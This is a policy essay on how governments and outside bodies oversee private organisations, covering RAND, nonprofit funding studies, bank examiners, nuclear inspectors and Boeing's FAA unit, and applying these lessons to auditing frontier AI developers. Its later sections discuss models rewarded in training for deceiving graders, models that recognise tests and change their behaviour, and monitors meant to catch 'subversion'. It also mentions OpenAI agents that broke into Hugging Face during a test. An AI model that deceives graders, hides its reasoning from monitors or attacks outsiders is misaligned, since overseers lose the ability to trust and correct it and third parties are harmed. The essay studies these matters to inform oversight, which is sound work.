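The company, university or nonprofit that operates a centre normally appoints its director, although the Energy Department must approve the choice at its laboratories. The rules require a centre to work objectively and independently, so the sponsor decides what the centre studies but should not dictate its findings. Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre and how well the centre has performed. *Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's rules, has separate sections on reviewing and closing centres.

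Privileged access gives the sponsor leverage over the operator, as RAND found in 1971. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, had copied a secret history of the Vietnam War that RAND was storing, and newspapers began to publish it that June. Within weeks the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, ordered the Air Force to take custody of the classified documents at RAND's offices. RAND's president, Henry Rowen, left the following year. Because RAND's analysts worked with secret material every day, the government could hurt the organisation without cancelling a contract. RAND survived partly because it had begun to study health, housing and other civilian subjects. It still runs Project AIR FORCE.

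An operator can also lose the centre it runs. The University of California had run the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos since 1943, but in 2003, after lapses in security and financial control, the Energy Department decided to open the contract to competition. In 2006, a company in which the university was one of several partners took over. The government owned the site and the equipment, so it could change the management and keep the laboratory. An AI developer that trained its models in government-owned data centres might be in a position similar to the university's.

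The FFRDC rules could suit one part of a developer better than the whole. RAND runs its centres as separate units under a board that the government doesn't appoint, and an AI company could likewise create a unit for secret safety research. But a frontier developer sells to the same agencies the unit would advise. To satisfy the conflict-of-interest rules, it would probably have to keep the unit's information from its sales staff and perhaps stop bidding for some contracts.

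### Does public money make organisations quieter?

Cases such as Haga and RAND attract attention because something went wrong. Studies of larger numbers of organisations better show how public money usually affects them, although most cover charities and measure their political activity, which is narrower than autonomy. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) tested the common belief that charities won't oppose a government that funds them.

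Government funding could plausibly lead a charity to campaign less or more. A funded charity may fear punishment, or spend its time on grant applications instead of campaigns. Its managers may also misunderstand the law. In an American survey from 2000, 68% of nonprofit executives wrongly believed that government money barred them from lobbying. But a charity with a grant also has a budget to defend, and an agency that relies on a charity to run its shelters cannot easily drop it.

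One of their samples covered 1,236 American religious congregations in 1998, about 3% of which received government money for social services. Of the funded congregations, 59% had taken part in at least one of eight political activities, such as registering voters or lobbying officials, compared with 41% of the others. After the researchers allowed for size, religious tradition and other differences, funded congregations were more likely to take part in each activity, and four of the differences were statistically significant. The odds that a funded congregation had organised or joined a demonstration or march were more than three times those for other congregations.

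The other sample consisted of 229 nonprofits in Minneapolis and St Paul, followed from 1980 to 1994, of which 156 remained at the end. Of those with public money in 1980, 35% lobbied over the next four years, compared with 13% of those without. Chaves and colleagues then ran twelve statistical tests, using three measures of funding in four periods. None showed that funding suppressed lobbying. In three tests, funded groups were more likely to lobby later, and the other nine showed no clear effect.

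Self-selection makes these results hard to interpret. A congregation that already works with the city council is more likely both to apply for a grant and to lobby, so grants and lobbying may go together even if grants have no effect on lobbying. The researchers tried to correct for this by scoring each organisation's involvement in its community, which reduced the apparent effect in the congregations by about a quarter. In Minneapolis and St Paul they could also adjust for earlier lobbying in all but the first period. These corrections help, but they can't account for everything that leads an organisation to seek public money.

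Some organisations also refuse public money because they expect it to change them. The researchers mention the founder of a children's group in Ohio who turned down government funds so that it could remain "a pure voice for children". Comparing funded and unfunded groups cannot show how a grant would have changed that one. Any study of AI developers would have the same problem, because the developers with the firmest limits might be the least likely to bid for contracts that would test those limits.

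The samples also contained few congregations that relied heavily on the state. Only seven received more than a tenth of their income from government, and none received more than 27%. Dependence was greater in Minneapolis and St Paul, where 15% to 20% of the organisations got over two-thirds of their income from public sources. The researchers looked for a point at which the effect turned negative and found none, but accepted that they might have had too few cases.

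They could count lobbying but did not know what the lobbyists asked for. A charity that once criticised the welfare department and now petitions it for a larger grant would look just as active as before. Carré, Oosterlynck and colleagues, who surveyed nonprofits in Flanders, describe earlier evidence that groups more dependent on public money tend to prefer cooperating with officials to confronting them openly. The findings of Kim, Macindoe and Faulk (2025), in *How Revenue Sources Impact Nonprofit Advocacy*, were more reassuring. They sorted 19 kinds of engagement with policy into three types and found that a larger share of government funding was associated with more engagement of every type, including adversarial attempts to influence government.

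Later evidence is mixed. Groups on the European Union's lobbying register that got a larger share of their budget from governments spent less on lobbying. Researchers have also studied whether public grants drive away private donors, which would leave a charity more dependent on the state. Across sixty studies, public grants and private donations had almost no correlation, although the results of individual studies conflicted.

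This research is strong evidence that public money does not usually silence organisations, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when a government sets out to punish one. The Philanthropy Roundtable, which promotes private giving, argues that the freeze on federal grants in January 2025 exposed how vulnerable dependent charities were. Chaves and colleagues gathered their data in years when such retaliation was rare, and a charity that speaks freely under a tolerant funder may stop when the funder changes.

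### Why an AI developer is not a school

The first difference is that Haga would have had to close without its grant, whereas Anthropic could afford to lose its defence contract. The threat of withdrawing funds therefore gives a government less control over a rich developer than over a school, and gives the public less protection if the developer behaves badly. Small developers that rely on public computing time are closer to the school's position.

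There are also only five or so frontier developers. A rule that ministers may address only universities in general, or a described group of them, works because England has hundreds of universities and colleges. With so few developers, an official could describe a group that contained only one. Scarcity can also help the companies, because a government that needs the best models has few sellers to choose from, much like the council that failed to get cheaper student places in 1990.

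Commercial ownership makes the British and American arrangements harder to copy. Many of the people best able to assess a frontier model work for a developer or hold its stock, whereas the academics on the University Grants Committee did not own shares in the universities they judged. FFRDCs give up competing in exchange for access and steady funding. Few investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would accept those terms for the whole business.

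The most important difference is that an AI developer can more easily harm outsiders. Ofsted can leave worship to the diocese because a poor school assembly rarely harms anyone outside the building. A developer's values and limits are part of its core identity, but they also help determine whether its models assist a hacker or attack a stranger's computers. A public body could let the company choose its mission and leaders, but it could not ignore those limits as Ofsted ignores a catechism class. Timing also matters. The Dutch rule on withdrawing funds over six months gives pupils time to find another school, but six months' notice to OpenAI would not have protected Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the break-in.

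## What have inspectors in banks, nuclear plants and aircraft makers achieved?

Like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a failing bank, reactor or airliner can harm people who never dealt with the company responsible. American regulators have therefore put inspectors inside private companies in all three industries, where they see far more of the daily work than a school inspector does. The companies keep their owners and choose their own directors and customers. The best evidence of what inspectors achieve comes from banking, because economists have compared banks that followed the same rules but received different amounts of supervision.

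### Examiners inside the banks

The largest American banks have resident examiners, officials who supervise a single bank all year and often have desks in its offices. Some work for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks. Others work for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which also supervises the holding companies that own banks. They read loan files, risk reports and board papers, and question managers about them.

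Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (least worrying) to 5 and keep the rating secret, as Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) explain in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, a New York Fed working paper published in a journal in 2020. When examiners find a weakness, they usually send the bank a confidential instruction called a "matter requiring attention". The bank writes a plan to fix the weakness, and the supervisors approve the plan and check progress. If the bank delays, the supervisors can issue a public order, fine it, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

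Such an order can affect who runs a bank. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing until it improved its governance. The bank agreed to replace four directors that year, though its shareholders still elected the new ones. The limit on growth lasted until June 2025.

Supervisors spend more time on risky banks, so simply comparing heavily and lightly supervised banks would make supervision look harmful. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since 1913 while the banks inside them changed. At the end of 2014, the largest bank holding company in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, and the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A medium-sized bank can therefore be among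 the most important in its district while a similar bank elsewhere gets little attention. According to supervisors' time records for 2006–2014, the top five or so banks in a district received at least twice as many hours as comparable banks.

The economists then matched each top bank with two similar banks in other districts over the years 1991–2014. In the 2019 version of Hirtle and colleagues' paper, the closely supervised banks' share of bad loans was about a quarter lower, and their earnings varied 60% as much. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. The differences were largest in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage.

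An earlier summary by Hirtle and colleagues was less favourable on one point, reporting that the banks' shares had lower returns as well as lower risk. The economists also worked for one of the supervisors they were studying, and they could not rule out that local competition explained part of the difference. More importantly, the matched sample contained no closely supervised bank with more than $100 billion in assets, because banks that large had no equivalents elsewhere. The results therefore provide little evidence about the banks with the largest resident teams, which are the ones a frontier AI developer would most resemble.

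### Two supervisors for five states

A sharper test came in 1983, when the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, botched the move of its office for five southern states from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts mostly made home loans, but Congress had recently allowed them to make riskier property investments. Of the office's 48 supervisory staff, 37 resigned rather than move, leaving two field supervisors to watch almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Normal supervision did not return for about two years.

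*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) treats the move as a natural experiment, because it had nothing to do with the thrifts' condition and left their rules unchanged. Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. In their 2018 draft, they estimated that by the end of 1985 the unsupervised thrifts had put an extra 7% of their assets into riskier property investments. These thrifts also grew 15–21% faster on average.

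The thrifts used accounting devices to slightly raise their reported capital, which absorbs losses, relative to assets. Their core capital fell by about one percentage point over the same period, so their filings made them look safer than before.

Two comparisons suggest that oil prices do not explain the increase in risk, although Texas and Louisiana depended on oil. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change. In early 1986 the other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign, and the increase in risky investment stopped. By a rough calculation, the lapse in supervision caused 24 additional failures and cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion.

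The experiment removed nearly all supervision at once, so it cannot show what a moderate cut would do. The Federal Reserve Board announced such a cut in October 2025, of about 30% of its own supervision and regulation staff, though the regional Reserve Banks employ most of the examiners.

### When examiners defer to the bank

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Examiners stationed at a bank are especially exposed to it because they see the bank's staff every day, depend on them for information and may hope to work there. The examiner who led the supervision of Riggs Bank in Washington took a senior job at the bank in 2002. Senate investigators later found that he had told his staff at the regulator to keep a memorandum about the accounts of the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet out of the regulator's database.

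After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the danger. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) recounts that Dudley gave him unlimited access on condition that the results stayed secret. In 2009 Beim reported that examiners deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own bosses, who weakened findings to reach consensus. One supervisor told him that they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

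The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed had fired in 2012 after she spent seven months examining Goldman Sachs. According to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014), she claimed she was fired for following Beim's recommendations. The Fed denied firing her for criticizing Goldman, and the courts dismissed her case on legal grounds without deciding who was right.

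Beim's interviews are consistent with the studies of bank supervision. An examiner who softens half of her findings may still restrain a bank more than having no examiner would. Hirtle and colleagues also had to leave the largest banks supervised by the New York Fed out of their study.

The main remedies are meant to weaken personal ties between examiners and banks. Since December 2005, senior examiners have had to wait a year before joining a bank they supervised, and regulators generally move lead examiners to another bank after about five years. But supervisors can lose knowledge of a bank when examiners rotate. The Fed's inspector general found that JPMorgan's supervisors lost much of their knowledge of its chief investment office when they were reorganised in 2011. The next year the office lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. A Federal Reserve team had recommended a full examination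 of the office in 2009, but the New York Fed never carried it out, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by National Review.

The Heritage Foundation's *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* argues that Beim wrongly treated regulatory capture as a management problem, and that giving regulators more power makes capture worse. Hirtle and colleagues cite research showing that a bank that switches supervisor typically gets a better rating from the new one, so banks can benefit from having several regulators to choose from. But the Dallas episode is strong evidence against reducing supervision, because risk rose sharply after the supervisors left.

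Examiners can also find problems but fail to act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors were too slow to make the bank fix them.

### Two sets of inspectors at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. They can go anywhere in the plant without notice, and they report to the agency's regional offices. The NRC publishes most findings and grades them by colour, from green for minor problems to red for the most serious. It can fine the owner, shut down a reactor or revoke its licence. The owner still appoints the managers and decides how much to invest, within the terms of the licence.

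Resident inspectors at nuclear plants face similar pressures to bank examiners. In a review of nuclear workers' safety for a federal commission, the consultancy StoneTurn (2011) heard from one person that inspectors had to become cosy with their plant or risk being ostracised. StoneTurn could not verify the claim, but thought it plausible because NRC headquarters had sympathised with a plant owner about its finances.

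In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut early for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the coolant. Just before the discovery, the NRC had rated the plant among its best performers. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost of a shutdown to the owner had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running.

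A second group of inspectors comes from the industry itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told utilities to set and police their own standards of excellence, because following government rules did not guarantee safety. That December the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly in the hope of avoiding stricter regulation.

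INPO relies on peer review. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They watch people work, interview managers and grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO also examines the support the plant gets from its owner's head office, so its criticism can reach the executives who control the budget.

INPO cannot fine anyone or close a reactor, but at a private annual meeting it tells the utilities' chief executives which plants did well and which did badly, a practice StoneTurn describes as "management by embarrassment". Plants also face financial pressure because their insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own together, requires them to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums.

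The public does not see the grades, though the NRC can read INPO's plant assessments. INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely in private, and it defended that secrecy through nine years of litigation with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. In 1985 a review led by industry figures recommended naming the best and worst plants, but the industry rejected that recommendation and no others. StoneTurn thought publication would increase INPO's influence, but wanted the owners to release the findings themselves.

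### How much credit does the institute deserve?

American nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from roughly seven a year in 1980 to 0.36 by the time of StoneTurn's report. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill called INPO a central element, and perhaps the most important one, in the nuclear industry's transformation.

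*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the fullest account of how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the utilities' fear that an accident at one plant would turn the public and regulators against all of them. That fear gave utilities a reason to correct any among them that were careless. Most were also regional monopolies at the time, so they lost little by sharing what they had learned.

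Nobody can measure INPO's contribution as precisely as Kandrac and Schlusche measured the effect of losing supervisors, because every American nuclear utility joined, leaving no plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its own rules and inspections in the same years, and plants had commercial reasons to improve. The economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, after electricity reform led utilities to sell their reactors to companies that profited from running them reliably.

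Good performance could also fade. StoneTurn praised Entergy for turning the troubled Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts into a safe one. By 2015 the NRC had put Pilgrim in its lowest category for a plant still allowed to run, and Entergy closed it in 2019. INPO reviewed the plant throughout. INPO probably deserves substantial credit for better training and for spreading lessons between plants, which government inspectors were less able to do. But the evidence does not separate its effect from the NRC's.

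### Boeing employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner design before airlines can fly it, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, a unit of about 1,500 employees acts for the FAA in approving drawings and test results. The FAA once appointed such engineers individually, and they reported directly to it. Under the system Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers.

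Delegation saves money and uses engineers who understand the aircraft. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The risk is that the engineers' careers depend on the company whose work they approve, much as an accounting firm depends on the clients it audits.

The Boeing 737 MAX exposed that risk. Boeing had added software called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the wings might lose lift. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

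In September 2020 the House transportation committee reported that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had known about a 2012 simulator test but had not told the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

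An international panel of aviation regulators had also criticised the arrangement in October 2019. It found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge it properly and that the FAA office overseeing Boeing's unit, with about 45 people, had too few staff. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary disagreed, concluding in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that more FAA involvement would not necessarily have produced a safer aircraft. That is possible, since FAA engineers might also have accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots, but they could not question a test result that nobody had shown them.

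Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual engineers who act for it at large manufacturers and give them advisers inside the agency. It must review critical design features before delegating them, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows fines for supervisors who interfere with the engineers' work.

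These reforms did not end the pressure. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation against the engineers. The month before, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA responded by limiting production of the aircraft and putting more of its own inspectors in Boeing's factories. Its head, Mike Whitaker, later admitted that the agency had been too hands-off. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million, partly over an allegation that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to approve an aircraft so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member believed the aircraft fell short of the standards.

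### Employers, powers and secrets

| | Bank examiners | NRC inspectors | INPO reviewers | Boeing's FAA unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Public agency | Public agency | Industry institute or another utility | Boeing |
| Legal power | Agency can order changes | Agency can order changes or a shutdown | None | Can approve work for the FAA |
| Who sees findings | Bank and supervisors; formal orders are public | Mostly public | Utilities and the NRC | Boeing and the FAA |
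| Sanction | Fines, limits on growth | Fines, loss of licence | Embarrassment, higher premiums | FAA can refuse approval or take work back |

Beim's interviews show that public employment does not make an inspector independent, but a bank examiner who angers the bank still has an employer with no interest in the bank's profits. A Boeing engineer who delays a delivery answers to managers whose targets depend on that delivery. The FAA can reduce this conflict by approving the engineer's appointment, but cannot remove it while Boeing controls the engineer's pay and promotion.

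Legal power matters even when an agency rarely uses it, because an informal request carries more weight if an order could follow. Anthropic has compared the role of the evaluators working inside it with that of bank examiners, but these evaluators cannot back their requests with an order. But legal power did not help at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors knew about the weaknesses and waited to act.

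Secrecy encourages frankness, and in banking it can also prevent a run by frightened depositors. But it also means outsiders cannot tell when an inspector has been too lenient. Hirtle and Kovner reviewed research on bank supervision and found that disclosure gives investors useful information, but that its separate effect on banks is hard to identify. At nuclear plants, INPO can keep its grades from the public with less risk because a regulator with legal power is allowed to read its reports. The Boeing engineers' silence was more dangerous because the FAA was relying on them to tell it what the company knew.

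None of these inspectors normally chooses a company's mission, strategy or leaders. The most direct intervention in leadership came from INPO, which has no legal power. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, for new management, and the company's president and chief executive both left in 1988. If an AI developer joins a private scheme to avoid government control, its competitors could still influence who runs it.

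### Does peer review need a regulator in reserve?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspector, criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, but it got the changes it wanted only once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed the reactors and was deciding when they could reopen. This suggests that INPO's influence depended partly on the NRC's power. Rees also considered that power important, since an owner who ignored a private warning from INPO might have to deal with the NRC next.

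The chemical industry tried something similar with far weaker sanctions. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American manufacturers launched a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow its codes, but for years nobody outside the companies checked whether they did, and the trade association expelled no one for failing. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies, and possibly more slowly. This shows that a regulator in the background is not enough to make a private scheme work if the scheme itself has neither inspections nor penalties. It does not show what would happen without a regulator, because the companies operated under environmental law throughout.

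Nuclear operators outside the United States had peer reviews but often lacked the pressure that made INPO effective. They formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, to organise reviews across borders. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. Peer reviewers could advise the company, but no independent authority was ready to make it act. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry found that the regulator and the company had both known since 2006 that a large tsunami could cut off the plant's power, and it described the regulator as captured by the industry.

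Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that William Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, wanted an oil-drilling version of INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety body, but only in addition to strong federal regulation. The commission also doubted that the American Petroleum Institute could police the industry while lobbying for it, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. In 2011 the oil companies nevertheless set up a Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

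Frontier AI developers are more like those oil companies than like the utilities of 1979. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and a reviewer on loan from one would see another's unreleased models. Like the utilities, they fear that one company's accident will bring new rules for everyone. But a utility that ignored INPO could lose its operating licence, whereas American AI developers do not need a licence to operate.

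## What can an audit check without taking decisions away from the developer?

With no licence for a regulator to revoke, an auditor who finds fault with an American AI developer has little besides the report to make the company change. How far the audit limits the developer depends on what the auditor checks, which could be:

- whether a public claim is true;
- whether the developer follows its own safety policy;
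- whether it meets a standard that somebody else wrote;
- whether a particular decision, such as releasing a model, was right.

The developer gives up more of its own judgement as audits move from checking its claims to judging its releases. An auditor who checks whether public claims are true leaves the developer free to choose what it claims. If the auditor reports on compliance with the developer's safety policy, the developer still writes the policy, but managers can no longer quietly make exceptions. An audit against an outside standard replaces the developer's view of what is safe enough with someone else's. An auditor who judges a release answers the same question as the company's leaders and may reach a different answer.

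Audits that take fewer decisions away from the developer do not always need less access. Checking that managers signed the right forms before a release might take a few days, while checking one sentence about how the company trained its model could take months inside its most secret systems, even if the developer keeps every decision.

### One claim, checked four ways

Suppose a developer announces that training gave its new model no incentive to deceive. The claim mainly concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then strengthens the behaviour that scored well. If the model falsely reports that it tested some software and still gets full marks, training has rewarded it for deceiving.

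To check the claim, the auditor must see how the scoring worked. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, calls this a training-run assessment. The auditor can examine copies of the model saved during training, records of its attempts, the tasks and rewards, the example answers it learned from, and how staff responded to warning signs. The auditor could then draw a random sample of attempts and check whether those in which the model misled the scorer earned high marks. Comparing earlier and later copies would show whether the model became more deceptive.

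The developer's own wording sets the standard for passing the audit, and "no incentive" is a very demanding standard. If the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen attempts and finds no rewarded lies, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. A training run of 10 million attempts could still contain almost 10,000 rewarded lies, even if the auditor recognised every lie in the sample.

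There is also evidence against such a sweeping claim. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a July 2026 paper that found that the reinforcement learning developers use in production increases reward-seeking, where models do whatever they believe their grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from deception, but it gives a model a reason to deceive a grader it can fool. A careful developer would make a narrower claim, such as that its staff found fewer than one rewarded lie in every thousand attempts they checked.

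Suppose the developer's policy requires staff to review every task in which the model gained from deception, and to correct the scoring before training continues. To check compliance, the auditor needs the policy, the list of flagged tasks, dated records of the corrections, and interviews with the engineers. The developer still sets the pass mark, although the auditor has to decide what counts as a correction. The result may differ from the check on the public claim, because staff could follow the policy exactly and still miss thousands of rewarded lies, or ignore it in a training run that happened to reward few.

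An outside standard might limit rewarded deception to one in 10,000 attempts. Whoever wrote the standard would set the pass mark, and a developer that missed it would have to change its training methods. The auditor would need the same records as for the public claim, but a much larger sample. Such a standard would be hard to write today. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges that technical standards are lacking even for testing what models can do, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare.

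Finally, suppose the developer finds that training rewarded some deception, then retrains the model, adds monitoring and releases it. To judge whether the release was right, the auditor would need to know how well the retraining and monitoring worked, who would use the model, how much harm its deception could do, and what the downsides of a delay would have been. People disagree about how much risk is worth taking, so there is no agreed pass mark, and an auditor who set one would be making the board's decision for it.

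A narrower check would leave the decision with the developer. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a holistic review, an assessor follows the developer's reasoning from its test results to its decision and checks for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. For example, the assessor might report that nobody had tested the monitoring on the retrained model. The developer's board could still release the model, but it could no longer claim that the evidence supported the release.

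Poor reasoning of this kind may be common. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticises Anthropic for saying, without making its reasoning clear, that it had ruled out dangerous capabilities. It also criticises developers for sometimes testing models without tools that real users would give them, so that the results understate what the models can do. These criticisms rest on selected examples from public reports. The companies may have had better evidence in private, and an auditor with access could check whether they did.

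### How sure can the auditor be?

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit can support. They measure the strength of the evidence, not how demanding the standard is, so an auditor could check a very modest claim at a very high AAL.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can examine | What they still take on trust | Expected readiness (January 2026) |
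|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; selected documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some inner workings of several systems; samples of training logs and data; decision records; staff | That the samples are typical and the company is not deliberately deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
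| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant staff; any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, chips and data centres, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

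At AAL-1, an auditor of the deception claim could question the model and watch for lies, but would have to accept the company's written statements about training. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adapt their behaviour, so the questioning might also mislead the auditor. An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but it cannot rule out concealment or undisclosed models. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level.

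An AAL-2 auditor could read samples of the training logs, repeat some of the developer's own tests, and interview the people who ran them. The auditor would also verify that customers were using the model that had been tested. These checks could expose carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and differences between policy and practice in the areas examined. They would probably miss a training run that the company had hidden.

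At AAL-3, auditors would look for hidden training by accounting for the company's computing power. If its chips had done far more work than the disclosed projects required, the company would have to explain the difference. Auditors could detect most concealment this way, but not tampering with the monitoring equipment or collusion between several parties. AAL-4 is meant to withstand both. Several independent teams would inspect facilities at short notice, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think such audits may one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

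They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. That group might include any company that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the state of the art. When they wrote, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Their dates for both depend on investment that may not happen.

Cost is unlikely to be a leading developer's main objection. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost about 0.003% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The loss of privacy is more serious. AAL-3 auditors would have continuous access to internal communications about safety and would review major training runs and releases as they happened. They could not overrule anyone, but executives who know an outsider is reading their messages may decide more cautiously or stop writing down their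 doubts.

A high assurance level also cannot make up for a badly chosen question. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one inside the company. The developer's claim that its new model had no incentive to deceive could be true without covering that internal model. An accurate finding can also become outdated within days if the developer gives the model new tools or changes its safeguards.

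### Starting from a claim or a policy

In September 2026 Apollo Research published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, which focuses the work of evaluators inside AI companies on specific claims and public reports about those claims. The next day Apollo set out four claims about scheming that it thinks every safety case must make. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

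In November, OpenAI agreed to a pilot in which Apollo would assess whether its models could commit "subversion", meaning that they covertly work against their developers' intentions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims, which in plainer words are:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not produce it.
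3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

If the fourth claim is wrong and models can hide their reasoning, the second and third are weaker evidence of safety, because a clean record in tests and daily use may only mean that nobody noticed the subversion. If training did reward subversion, OpenAI would have to rely much more on its tests and monitors. Readers of Apollo's report could see which of these claims had failed, which they could not learn from a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe".

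UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that independent evaluators can check companies' claims about safety, but that evaluations cannot yet show with confidence that a system is safe.

Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to training data and records of how staff intervened in training. It will also see some unreleased OpenAI models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The pilot is close to AAL-2 in length and access, but it covers one risk rather than the whole company. Apollo had published its own list of necessary claims before OpenAI announced the pilot, so OpenAI apparently did not write all the questions. However, the contract lets OpenAI influence what Apollo can publish.

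*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In this policy, the developer describes how it will manage severe risks, including what it will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. According to the paper, such reviews are likely to improve compliance and reassure people inside and outside the company, but they also risk leaks, extra costs and damage to the company's reputation.

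The GovAI paper leaves open who could conduct the review and when, what information reviewers could use, how they could assess compliance, what they could disclose, and how their findings could guide development and release. For each question, it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

The developer's autonomy depends most on how the findings are used. The developer keeps its decision if the reviewer sends advice to the board. If a bad review automatically stops a release, the reviewer has a veto, although the company granted it and might be able to revoke it.

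### When weak promises pass

A developer audited only against its own promises can pass by promising very little. Suppose one company promises to check every large training run for cases where deception was rewarded, but misses one in twenty. Another promises only to "consider" the risk, and discusses it once a year. An honest auditor has to fail the first company and pass the second, even though the first does far more. If customers look only at the verdict, the more careful company has a reason to weaken its policy, and both have a reason to make fewer public claims.

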